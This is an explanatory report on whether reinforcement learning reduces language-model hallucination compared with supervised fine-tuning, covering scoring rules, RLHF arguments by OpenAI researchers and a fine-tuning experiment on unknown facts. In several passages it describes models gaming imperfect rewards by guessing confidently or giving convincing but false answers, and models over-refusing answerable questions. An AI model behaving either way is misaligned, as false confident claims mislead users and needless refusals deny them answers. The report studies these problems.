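# Does reinforcement learning reduce hallucination compared with behavior cloning?

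## What hallucination, behavior cloning and reinforcement learning mean here

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece by assigning a probability to every possible next piece. These models often produce fluent but false sentences, usually called hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a typical example. OpenAI staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

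Developers use two methods to turn a model trained on a large body of text into an assistant. In behavior cloning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and they adjust it towards the ones that score well. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI researchers, notably John Schulman, argued that behavior cloning teaches a model to assert things it does not know and that RL can teach it not to. Whether they were right depends a lot on which errors one counts and how answers are scored.

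### Errors about the world and errors about a supplied text

When a chatbot answers a question from memory alone, such as who received an engineering award in 2010, a hallucination is a false claim about the world. Researchers call this task closed-book question answering. When a chatbot summarizes a news article that someone has pasted in, a hallucination is a claim that the article does not support, even if the claim happens to be true.

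Researchers have named this split differently over the years. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness to a source text and distinguishes "source knowledge" from "world knowledge". *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the terms factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination, as does *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). Other researchers speak of extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination, which is nearly the same division. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test built largely at Meta, defines an extrinsic hallucination as a statement inconsistent with the model's training data. By that definition, a model whose data end in September 2023 has not hallucinated if it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, though its answer is out of date and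 most studies would mark it wrong. Many test designers avoid this disagreement by requiring questions whose answers never change.

In this report, a hallucination is a plausible statement, asserted as fact, that is false or unsupported by what the model knows or was given. A model knows a fact if it can produce that fact from memory. A fact is unknown if the model cannot produce it however many times someone asks. The model's knowledge boundary separates the facts it knows from those it doesn't.

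The OpenAI argument concerns answers from memory. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, an essay that restates a talk by Schulman, separates requests grounded in a supplied text from requests for knowledge, and bases the case for reinforcement learning on the second kind. A person who writes an example summary of an article uses facts that the model can also read there, but a person who writes an example answer about an award may well use a fact the model has never learned. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, report a "hallucination" rate only for tasks such as summarizing, where the output should add nothing to the input. A change in that rate is therefore weak evidence about false answers from memory.

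### The stages of training

A language model is first pretrained on a huge collection of text to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. Training lowers the average of −log p(x) over the text, where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a passage x, so passages that people wrote become more probable. Sentences in the data aren't labeled as true or false. The resulting base model writes fluently but makes a poor assistant because, as Goldberg points out, it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

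Base models already hallucinate before fine-tuning. They can learn spelling from its patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on errors for such arbitrary facts, which holds even when the training text contains no errors. Roughly, if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The dispute is therefore about whether each later stage of training increases or reduces hallucination.

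Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with answers. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The model learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the text is now the demonstrator's answer. Training doesn't use the model's own answers, and it has no way to mark an answer as bad. The demonstrator can also be another model, as when developers train a public model on answers collected from ChatGPT.

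Reinforcement learning needs prompts and a way of scoring, with no model answers. The model writes a response, the score comes back as a number, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Leaving out an optional term, their objective for a prompt x and a response y was

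r(x, y) − β log [ π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward, π_RL(y | x) is the probability of the response under the model being trained, and π_SFT(y | x) is its probability under the supervised model that training started from. The second term penalizes drift from the supervised model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

A comparison of "RL" with "SFT" is therefore usually a comparison of SFT plus RL with SFT alone. Goldberg gives a practical reason for starting with SFT. If a model never writes "I don't know", rewards can't reinforce that reply, so he suggests teaching it by example first and then using rewards to teach the model when to give it.

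### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning raises whatever the score measures, and the scores in use measure quite different things.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score is a prediction of what people would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine responses to the same prompt and had them rank the set. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts they trained a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number for a response. Its training fits the rule

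P(labeler prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a gap of 2 means that the labeler would pick A about 88 percent of the time. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons, and the reward models matched the choices of contractors outside their training group about 70 percent of the time.

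Such a score reflects truth only as far as the labelers notice it and care about it. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected training data. OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post for ChatGPT that "during RL training, there's currently no source of truth", and that trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive. An answer that confidently gives a false date can therefore score well if no labeler checks it.

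Fact checks can replace the labelers. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), the researchers sampled several responses to a prompt, gave each claim a truthfulness score, and treated the response with the higher average as the preferred one. The scores came either from reference texts or from the model's own confidence in the claim. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), the researchers sampled ten responses per prompt, checked each with an automatic fact-checking tool called VeriScore, and paired the two with the widest gap in the share of claims that passed. The gap had to exceed 0.1, and the two lengths had to be within 10 percent of each other so that the preferred and rejected responses didn't differ mainly in length. That left 3,700 pairs.

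Pairs like these are often the training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the same preference rule but needs no separate reward model (*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, 2026). DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. Whether it counts as reinforcement learning is partly a matter of taste. Goldberg includes any method with an external score, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* classes DPO as "offline" RL, since the model learns from a fixed set of pairs and writes nothing new during training. "Preference training" is a safer name for the whole family. If DPO with fact-checked pairs reduces hallucination, that is at best indirect evidence about RL with a human-preference reward.

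A simpler method is to check the final answer automatically. A program or a second model compares the response with a known answer, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Developers can run this check millions of times at little cost. But this binary reward gives "I don't know" the same 0 as a wrong answer. If the model has a probability c of guessing right, its average reward is c for guessing and 0 for abstaining, so guessing is better whenever c is above zero. A blind guess at someone's birthday, for example, has an average reward of 1/365. Kalai and colleagues prove the general version for benchmarks with binary grading: whatever a test-taker believes about the answer, abstaining is never the best response. Their result is about tests, but the same arithmetic applies when the grade is used as a training reward. A ternary reward removes the tie by scoring abstention above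 a wrong answer and below a right one.

### Calibration

A language model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, measured confidence in two ways on SimpleQA, their set of 4,326 short factual questions with a single answer each. They prompted models to give a best guess and state their confidence as a percentage. A perfectly calibrated model would be right on 75 percent of the answers it gave with 75 percent confidence. They also asked a model the same question 100 times and compared how often its most common answer came up with how often answers that frequent were correct.

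The two ways of measuring calibration gave different results. All the models overstated their confidence when asked to give it as a number. When the same question was asked repeatedly, answers that a model gave more often were more likely to be correct, and for OpenAI's o1-preview an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. A finding that some kind of training harms calibration should therefore be reported with the method used to measure calibration.

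Pretraining alone pushes a model towards calibration, at least in a weak sense. Kalai and colleagues show that if a base model systematically put too much probability on the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its training loss, so ordinary optimization tends to remove the excess. Reinforcement learning optimizes a different quantity and doesn't guarantee this.

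Good calibration does not stop a model from hallucinating. A model can be right 30 percent of the time on questions where its confidence is 30 percent and still state every answer without expressing doubt. A program that answers a short list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it would be badly calibrated in their sense. Calibration provides the information needed to abstain sensibly, but whether a model abstains depends on what its training rewarded.

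### Counting right, wrong and missing answers

On closed-book questions, each response is correct, wrong or an abstention. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30, "hallucination rate" can refer to several different numbers.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Wrong answers over all questions | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Wrong answers over attempted questions | 20 / (50 + 20) | about 29% |
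| Wrong answers over everything not correct | 20 / (20 + 30) | 40% |

"Hallucination rate" can refer to any of three error rates, which all count wrong answers but divide by different totals. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, divides by all questions. Bang and colleagues divide by attempted questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* divides by all questions not answered correctly, including those answered partially. This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

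Dividing errors by attempted questions instead of all questions can reverse a comparison between models. On short questions drawn from Wikipedia, Bang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was wrong on 48 percent of the questions it attempted, and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 45 percent. But the Llama model declined 83 percent of the questions and GPT-4o only 4 percent, so their error rates over all questions were about 8 and 43 percent. The Llama model also answered only 9 percent of the questions correctly, against 53 percent for GPT-4o.

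Training that makes a model abstain more often, without making it better at telling what it knows, lowers its error rate over all questions but not over attempted questions. If the model in the table abstained at random on half of the questions it now attempts, it would have 25 right, 10 wrong and 65 abstentions. Its errors over all questions would halve to 10 percent, while its errors over attempted questions would stay at 29 percent. Real interventions can lower both rates by different amounts. Şenol tested a prompting method that makes models assess their knowledge before they answer. Errors over all questions fell from 13.1 to 8.9 percent, about a third, and errors over attempted questions fell from 13.1 to 10.3 percent, about a fifth.

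Accuracy alone doesn't measure how often a model gives wrong answers, because a model can also abstain. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24 percent of questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly. Their error rates were 75 and 26 percent, because gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half the questions and o4-mini on almost none.

Over-refusal means abstaining on a question that the model could have answered correctly. Measuring it properly requires first finding out what the particular model knows, because a model may not retain every fact it saw in training. Bang and colleagues instead count every refusal on their Wikipedia questions as over-refusal, on the ground that most models have trained on Wikipedia. This method can count "I don't know" as a mistake when it is the right reply.

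Some evaluators use a single score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. An answer with probability c of being right then earns c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. At a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The model in the table would gain 50 points for its correct answers and lose 180 for its wrong ones, for a total of −130, while a model that abstained on all 100 questions would score 0.

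## The argument as OpenAI researchers and others stated it

Leo Gao of OpenAI set out the core of the argument in December 2021, for behavior cloning in general, whether the model writes text or acts in another environment. A model that imitates a person also imitates how confidently the person acts, and this goes wrong wherever the two have different information. OpenAI made the same argument in one line when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In a talk at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, Schulman used it to explain hallucination and proposed reinforcement learning as part of the remedy. Goldberg restated the talk more bluntly the same month.

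### Imitating someone who knows more

Suppose a person has more common sense than a model and so rarely needs to ask a clarifying question. A model that learns from that person's demonstrations will ask just as rarely. It then lacks information that the person had, and it has to act anyway. Gao described the result with a formula from elementary probability:

P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) · P(h)

Here x is what the model writes or does, and h is the information that the demonstrator had and the model lacks. P(h) is the probability that the model gives to each possible h, P(x | h) is the probability that a demonstrator with that information would produce x, and the sum runs over every possible h. Drawing x from the left-hand side gives the same distribution as guessing an h at random according to P(h), then doing what a demonstrator who had actually seen that h would do. The model need not go through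 these steps internally.

One question in SimpleQA, the test by Wei and colleagues, is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A demonstrator who has looked up the answer, Michio Sugeno, writes the name without hedging. Suppose the model has narrowed the field to ten researchers and assigns each a probability P(h) of 1/10. Given any h, the demonstrator states the name plainly, so the imitator gives each name one time in ten, is wrong nine times in ten, and never expresses doubt. The probability of "I don't know" is a sum of the same form, and every term in it is zero because a demonstrator who has seen the answer never writes that.

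The training loss pushes the model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. If the model moved half of its probability to "I don't know" on a question that the demonstrator answered, the demonstrator's answer would become half as probable, and the loss on that example would rise by log 2, or about 0.69. Nothing in the data would make up for the increase if demonstrators never write "I don't know". If they write it on 5 percent of such questions, and the model can't predict which ones, its loss is lowest when it also abstains 5 percent of the time, whether it knows 90 percent of the answers or 10 percent.

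In one sense this imitator is well calibrated. If someone asks it the award question 100 times, it gives each name about ten times, and each name has a one in ten chance of being right, so frequency matches accuracy. But Gao used "miscalibration" to mean that a model acts more confidently than its knowledge warrants. A model can have this fault and still pass a calibration test based on repeated sampling.

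The fault can occur even when the model has all the facts the demonstrator has. Gao imagined an environment where using a calculator slightly reduces the reward. A person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses one, and a model that is bad at mental arithmetic will copy the person's habit and get sums wrong. Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrator will collect information it doesn't need and then ignore it, so its decisions are as poor as the demonstrator's. Gao considered this less dangerous, though it could lead people to underestimate the model.

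In theory, developers could fix the problem by putting everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt. Gao thought this impractical because people rely on so much unstated information, and if the developers leave something out, the model guesses without warning. Gao also expected the problem to persist in models more capable than people, since the imitation objective gives no incentive for calibration at any scale.

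In Gao's view, reinforcement learning gives a model an incentive to be calibrated, because a model that is consistently overconfident or underconfident earns less reward. But a reward function rarely captures everything its designers want, and a strongly optimized model can score well in ways they never intended. Gao called this "goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. A model trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning could have the faults of either method, both or neither, depending on how much the second stage changes it.

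### From the ChatGPT launch to Schulman's talk

In its ChatGPT launch post, OpenAI listed plausible but false answers first among the model's limitations and gave three reasons they were hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth, and training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer. The third reason was Gao's argument. OpenAI wrote that supervised training misleads the model because "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows" and not on what the demonstrator knows.

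According to the same list of limitations, ChatGPT could claim not to know the answer to a question and then answer correctly after a slight rephrasing. Later versions of the argument mostly leave out this complication. It suggests that what a model knows depends partly on how the question is worded, so a single "I don't know" doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

OpenAI nonetheless listed among ChatGPT's safety measures substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs, which it credited to RLHF. To show progress, it published two models' replies to a prompt about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the premise and wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506. OpenAI chose this single example, and since both models had gone through RLHF, it can't show what reinforcement learning adds to supervised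 training.

Schulman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and, according to Manke, who interviewed him for UC Berkeley, led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. His talk was titled "RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT", a reference to the honest chatbot that Elon Musk had just promised to build. The fullest written account of it is a report by the AI news site The Decoder. Schulman divided hallucinations into two kinds. In the first, the model completes a pattern: it fails to express its uncertainty, accepts a false premise, or carries on from an earlier mistake. In the second, it guesses wrong.

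His explanation starts from a simplified picture of the network as a knowledge graph, a web of facts that the model learned in pretraining. In this picture, fine-tuning teaches the model a function that reads from the graph and puts the facts into words. One training example might ask for the genre of *Star Wars* and give the answer "Sci-Fi". If that fact is already in the graph, the model learns only the behavior of looking it up and outputting it.

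Another example might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". If the pretraining data didn't contain the film, this example teaches the model to produce a plausible title when the graph contains none. An accurate example can therefore teach a model to make things up, because its effect depends on whether that particular model knows the answer. Other examples can have the opposite effect and teach a model to withhold facts it has.

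Schulman thought the problem would also affect models that learn from other models' answers, and gave the example of Alpaca, an early open model trained on output from OpenAI's systems. He predicted that a small model with a small graph would learn to follow instructions from ChatGPT's answers, but would also learn to hallucinate more often. Goldberg added that a model trained this way may also copy the other model's abstentions and decline questions it could have answered.

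Schulman proposed a two-part remedy, which assumes that a model has some usable signal of whether it knows an answer. He believed that models do, at least for simple questions. First, the training examples should include replies that express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error. Imitation can teach the model to write such replies but not when to use them, because that depends on what the model knows. Reinforcement learning then teaches the "behavioral boundaries", the points where the model should switch from answering to hedging. Schulman also wanted models to retrieve and cite sources, as OpenAI's WebGPT did, so that they rely less on memory.

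Goldberg had considered two other arguments for reinforcement learning before he heard Schulman's. The first was that a question usually has many good answers, but supervised training penalizes the model for departing from the one the demonstrator wrote. He never found this convincing, because supervised training works well in practice. He gave more weight to the second, that demonstrations contain only positive examples. A careless teacher who leaves out important cases can mislead a student who only watches, but not one who can propose answers and be told when they are wrong. Both arguments concern learning in general, while Schulman's concerns hallucination.

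In Goldberg's version, "supervised training teaches the model to lie". When the model doesn't know the demonstrated answer, it may memorize that question and answer, which does no harm but achieves little, since fine-tuning is meant to affect questions outside the training set. Or it may generalize, and learn to make up answers when it doesn't know them. Reinforcement learning doesn't push in this direction, he argued, because invented answers are mostly wrong and get bad scores over time.

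### Four claims inside the argument

The argument contains four separate claims, and any one of them could be false while the others are true.

1. Training a model to imitate answers it does not know teaches it to guess.
2. Demonstrators cannot put "I don't know" in the right places, because they do not know what the model knows.
3. A reward that ranks a correct answer above an abstention, and an abstention above a wrong answer, teaches the model when to abstain.
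4. RLHF, as developers practice it, supplies such a reward.

Goldberg wrote that the case against supervised training "provably holds", but he gave no proof, and claim 1 rests on an assumption about generalization. Gao's formula describes how an ideal imitator behaves on questions like those in its training set, but not how a few thousand unknown facts, scattered among many known ones, affect a real network's answers to other questions. That effect depends on how much the network memorizes the individual facts and how much it learns a general habit of answering, which only experiments can determine.

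Readers disputed this point in the comments on Goldberg's essay. One argued that Schulman's picture applies only when developers adjust the last few layers of the network, which leaves the graph fixed. If they adjust all the weights, as they usually do, "Solo" can enter the graph, and fine-tuning becomes more pretraining, which the commenter assumed does not teach a model to make things up. The point about new facts entering the graph is fair, and it is Goldberg's memorization case. The assumption about pretraining is weak, because Kalai and colleagues showed that pretraining itself produces false answers about facts that appear only once in the data, and Gao had counted a base model's imitation of internet text as behavior cloning from the start. It remains unclear how much fine-tuning adds to the base model's existing tendency to make things up.

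Claim 2 is true of a contractor who writes answers by hand. A contractor may know that few people have heard of an award, but can't tell whether the model has. Goldberg pointed out that people can at most teach the model crude rules, such as never answering questions about a certain kind of subject. But developers can ask the model each question many times, see whether it ever gets the answer right, and write "I don't know" only where it doesn't. So claim 2 describes how companies collected demonstrations in 2022, but it doesn't establish a limit on supervised training itself.

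No one who made the argument defended claim 4 without reservation. OpenAI came closest when it credited RLHF with reducing untruthful outputs, and Schulman gave several reasons to doubt the claim. Claims 3 and 4 are often combined into the single statement that reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, though claim 3 is mostly arithmetic and claim 4 is about what human raters do.

### When abstaining pays

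Let p be the model's probability of answering a question correctly. A correct answer scores +1 and an abstention scores 0, and the letter c now stands for the penalty, so that a wrong answer scores −c. If the model answers, its average score is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−c) = p − c(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(1 + c) > c, and so

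p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 the model should answer only when it is more likely than not to be right. A penalty of 3 sets the threshold at 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90 percent. A penalty of zero gives the binary reward, with a threshold of zero. This is the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks, solved for the threshold instead of the penalty: their t/(1 − t) is the c that makes the threshold equal to t. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 percent, but their own formula gives 3.)

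If a correct answer scores R, an abstention A and a wrong answer W, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being correct exceeds (A − W) / (R − W). This threshold depends only on the relative spacing of the scores, so scores of 1, 0 and −1 set the same threshold as scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. Goldberg suggested very high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstentions and strongly negative ones for wrong answers, and warned that such a reward is hard to get right.

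A model facing 100 questions might have a 95 percent chance of being right on 60 of them and a 10 percent chance on the other 40. If it answers everything, it gets 57 + 4 = 61 right and 39 wrong on average. If it answers only the 60 and abstains on the rest, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong. Abstaining loses four correct answers and avoids 36 wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer determines which policy scores better.

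| Penalty c | Threshold | Answers all 100 | Answers only the 60 | Abstains on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 61 | 57 | 0 |
| 0.1 | about 9% | 57.1 | 56.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 22 | 54 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −290 | 30 | 0 |
| 20 | about 95.2% | −719 | −3 | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.1, the three scores are in the order that claim 3 requires, but the best policy is still to guess on every question, because a 10 percent chance of being right is just above the threshold. The order alone is therefore not enough to make a model abstain. The penalty also has to be large enough for the questions that the model is unsure about. With a penalty of 20, the best policy is to abstain on every question, including the 60 where the model is almost always right, so the reward encourages over-refusal.

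The example also assumes that the model can tell the two groups of questions apart. Suppose it can't, and the best it can do is assign all 100 questions their average chance of 61 percent. With a penalty of 1 it will answer all of them and get 39 wrong, as it did with no penalty. With a penalty of 9 it will answer none. No size of penalty will make it answer only the 60, because the reward can only act on a distinction that the model already makes or can learn to make from the scores. Schulman's belief that models can judge their own knowledge is therefore very important to the argument. Gao's statement that reinforcement learning rewards calibration holds if wrong answers are penalized, but under a pass-or-fail reward an overconfident model loses nothing by guessing.

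Schulman was later a co-author of SimpleQA, and the test reflects the same thinking. Wei and colleagues grade answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and suggest +1, 0 and −p as a possible single score, where p is a penalty like c above. At a penalty of 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90 percent of its attempted answers are correct, and in 2024 none of the eight OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested did. A response that names the wrong footballer but adds that it isn't totally sure is graded incorrect, just as a flat assertion would be. Training a model on these grades would therefore teach it to abstain, but not to use the milder expressions of doubt that Schulman also wanted. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that correct, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories, but defend them as better than two.

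If the penalty is fixed but unstated, the model learns one confidence threshold for answering in every situation. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question's instructions to give the threshold, as some national exams tell candidates how many points they lose for a wrong answer. A model that had learned to follow such instructions could guess freely in a quiz and be careful about a drug dose.

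### Whether human feedback supplies that reward

For claim 4 to hold, the reward model in RLHF would have to score abstentions well above wrong answers. Schulman's first doubt was that a reward model learns from rankings, and a ranking of two answers doesn't show how much better one of them is. The reward model does produce distances between answers, but they measure how consistently people prefer one to the other. Under the preference rule described earlier, if labelers pick a correct answer over "I don't know" 88 percent of the time, the gap between the two rewards is 2. If they pick "I don't know" over a wrong answer 73 percent of the time, that gap is 1. The confidence threshold for answering is then 1 / (2 + 1), or about 33 percent. It results from how often labelers agreed, and no one chose it. An obvious but harmless mistake can therefore get a lower reward than a dangerous one that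 labelers disagree about.

The reward can also rank answers in the wrong order. If labelers prefer a confident false answer to "I don't know" 60 percent of the time, the false answer gets the higher reward, and the model maximizes reward by guessing on every question. Schulman acknowledged that labelers often lack the information to verify a statement. The Decoder quotes him as saying that RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right".

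A simple model of the raters gives a sense of how many errors they have to catch. Suppose they catch a fraction q of wrong answers and score those −c, and score the rest +1 because they look right. The average score of a wrong answer is then

(1 − q) · 1 + q · (−c) = 1 − q(1 + c)

Abstaining can raise the expected score only if this is below zero, which requires q to be greater than 1 / (1 + c). With a penalty of 1, raters have to catch more than half of all errors before abstaining is worthwhile. If they catch 40 percent, the model that answers all 100 questions in the example above averages 68.8 points and the one that answers only the 60 averages 57.6. If they catch 80 percent, abstaining can help, but the threshold is 37.5 percent instead of 50. A larger penalty can compensate for missed errors, so claim 4 can still hold with imperfect raters, but whether it does depends on numbers that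 a company would have to measure.

Long answers make the task harder. Schulman noted that a ChatGPT response is rarely entirely wrong. More often it mixes true and false statements or is misleading without containing a clear falsehood, and in the extreme case there may be a single error in 100 lines of code. A rater ranking two such responses weighs accuracy against length, clarity and completeness, and the reward model receives only the ranking. The threshold formula assumes one question with one answer, so it doesn't apply directly to long answers.

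Even a correct reward has no effect on replies the model never writes, so Goldberg wanted to teach "I don't know" by example first. If a model writes it once in 10,000 responses, a run of 31,000 responses will contain about three abstentions to reward.

The β term in the InstructGPT objective, which penalizes drift from the supervised model, adds to the difficulty. If the supervised model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.0001 on some question and the new model raises it to 0.9, each abstention incurs a penalty of about 9.1β. If the supervised model had started at 0.1, the penalty would be about 2.2β. Gao objected that this term penalizes better calibration as much as any other change. Gao thought that adjusting β would probably not be enough, and that a better term would penalize corrections to the model's confidence lightly and all other changes heavily.

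A model that learns to abstain may do so too often. Goldberg worried about this for both supervised and reinforcement training, and called it an open research question. OpenAI had already seen this problem in ChatGPT. In the example, a model trained to be cautious may start declining some of the 60 questions it would almost always get right.

Both men looked for ways to rely less on human raters. Goldberg observed that models are good at judging whether two texts mean the same thing, because the task depends little on memory. He proposed having a second model compare each response with a person's reference answer, which would give reinforcement learning a source of truth. Schulman also expected AI models to help train other models, because "it's getting really hard for labelers to keep up". He considered the design of the reward an open problem and did not describe any solution that OpenAI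 had already built. A skeptical reader of Goldberg's essay pointed out that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT results, the RLHF models hallucinated more than the supervised ones.

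## Fine-tuning on unknown facts: the experiment of Gekhman and colleagues

Testing claim 1, that imitating unknown answers teaches a model to guess, requires finding out which answers the model doesn't know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this fact by fact for one Google model. They then varied the share of unknown facts in its fine-tuning data and measured how well it answered other questions. They cited Gao, Schulman and Goldberg as sources of the conjecture in claim 1.

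### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a public dataset of short questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", made from entries in Wikidata, a collaborative database of facts. Each entry links a subject to an answer through a relation, such as place of birth. The researchers dropped questions with more than one right answer. They also removed training examples that shared a person, place or other entity with the test set, so the model had to answer test questions from what it had learned in pretraining.

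They then counted how often the base model gave the correct answer to each question. They put four solved questions about the same relation at the start of each prompt, using ten different sets of four. For each set they recorded one greedy answer, which the model produces by always picking the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, which involve chance. This gave 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in total.

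| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | At least one right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | None right | None right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

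About a third of the questions were Unknown and about a quarter HighlyKnown. The grading had some error because an answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers by hand, 90 were wrong, and the other 10 paraphrased the reference or differed from it in how specific they were. But the Unknown grade was fairly reliable, since even after fine-tuning, no version of the model got more than 3.2 percent of the Unknown test questions right.

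Gekhman and colleagues could have guaranteed that facts were unknown by inventing them, but they worried that a model would learn invented facts differently from real ones. For example, if a model knows where Barack Obama was born, training it to say "London" changes what it already knows instead of adding a new fact.

### Slow learning, then damage

Each training set had 6,142 examples, and the share of Unknown ones ranged from none to all. Gekhman and colleagues trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point the model reproduced every training answer. They also noted which epoch had the best accuracy on a separate set of development questions, and it was usually between the fifth and the tenth. Ending training at that epoch is called early stopping.

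The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the early-stopping point it reproduced most of the Known examples (those in the top three grades) but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones.

A training set with more Unknown examples has fewer Known ones, so a drop in accuracy could come from either change. To separate the two effects, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples and trained again on what was left. With early stopping, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the Unknown examples were included. After 50 epochs, the models trained on Unknown examples were clearly less accurate, and the gap grew with the share of such examples.

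They also trained on one grade at a time, always with 6,142 examples.

| Grade of the training facts | Test accuracy, early stopping | Test accuracy, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |

Even the best scores are low because the model lacked the facts needed to answer a third of the test questions. The fall from 37.5 to 25.8 percent came from questions the base model could answer. Accuracy dropped from 95.6 to 55.8 percent on HighlyKnown test questions and from 52.9 to 36.6 percent on MaybeKnown ones.

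With early stopping, unknown facts did no measurable harm when the training data also included known facts, but they were a poor substitute for known facts. The evidence that they were harmless comes from the deletion test, which can't be run when every example is Unknown. At early stopping, the model trained only on Unknown facts was already six points behind the model trained on the natural mixture.

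Training on MaybeKnown facts worked better than training on HighlyKnown ones, which Gekhman and colleagues hadn't expected. Compared with HighlyKnown training, it raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions from 60.1 to 69.9 percent and barely lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown questions. This fits the part of Schulman's account that says fine-tuning teaches a model to look up facts it already has. Practice on facts the model recalls unreliably seems to teach this better than practice on facts it always recalls.

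The results also bear on the dispute under Goldberg's essay about whether fine-tuning can teach a network new facts. It can, since the model eventually reproduced every unknown answer. But the damage appeared as the model memorized them, whereas Goldberg had treated memorization as the harmless alternative to learning a bad habit.

### The linear model

Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship with a linear regression, using results from every mixture after every epoch:

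accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

Here K is the number of Known examples the model has learned to reproduce, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for Unknown examples. The formula accounts for 86 percent of the variation in test accuracy.

When the training set is half Known and half Unknown, the model has learned everything after 50 epochs, so K and U are both 0.5 and the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4 percent. If training had stopped when the model had learned all the Known examples and a tenth of the Unknown ones, U would be 0.05 and the predicted accuracy would be 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.4, or about 40.1 percent. Learning the remaining Unknown examples therefore lowers the predicted accuracy by 3.7 points. The measured accuracies for this mixture were 43.0 percent at early stopping and 38.8 percent after 50 epochs, a loss of 4.2 points. The formula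 gets the size of the loss about right but puts both accuracies two or three points too low.

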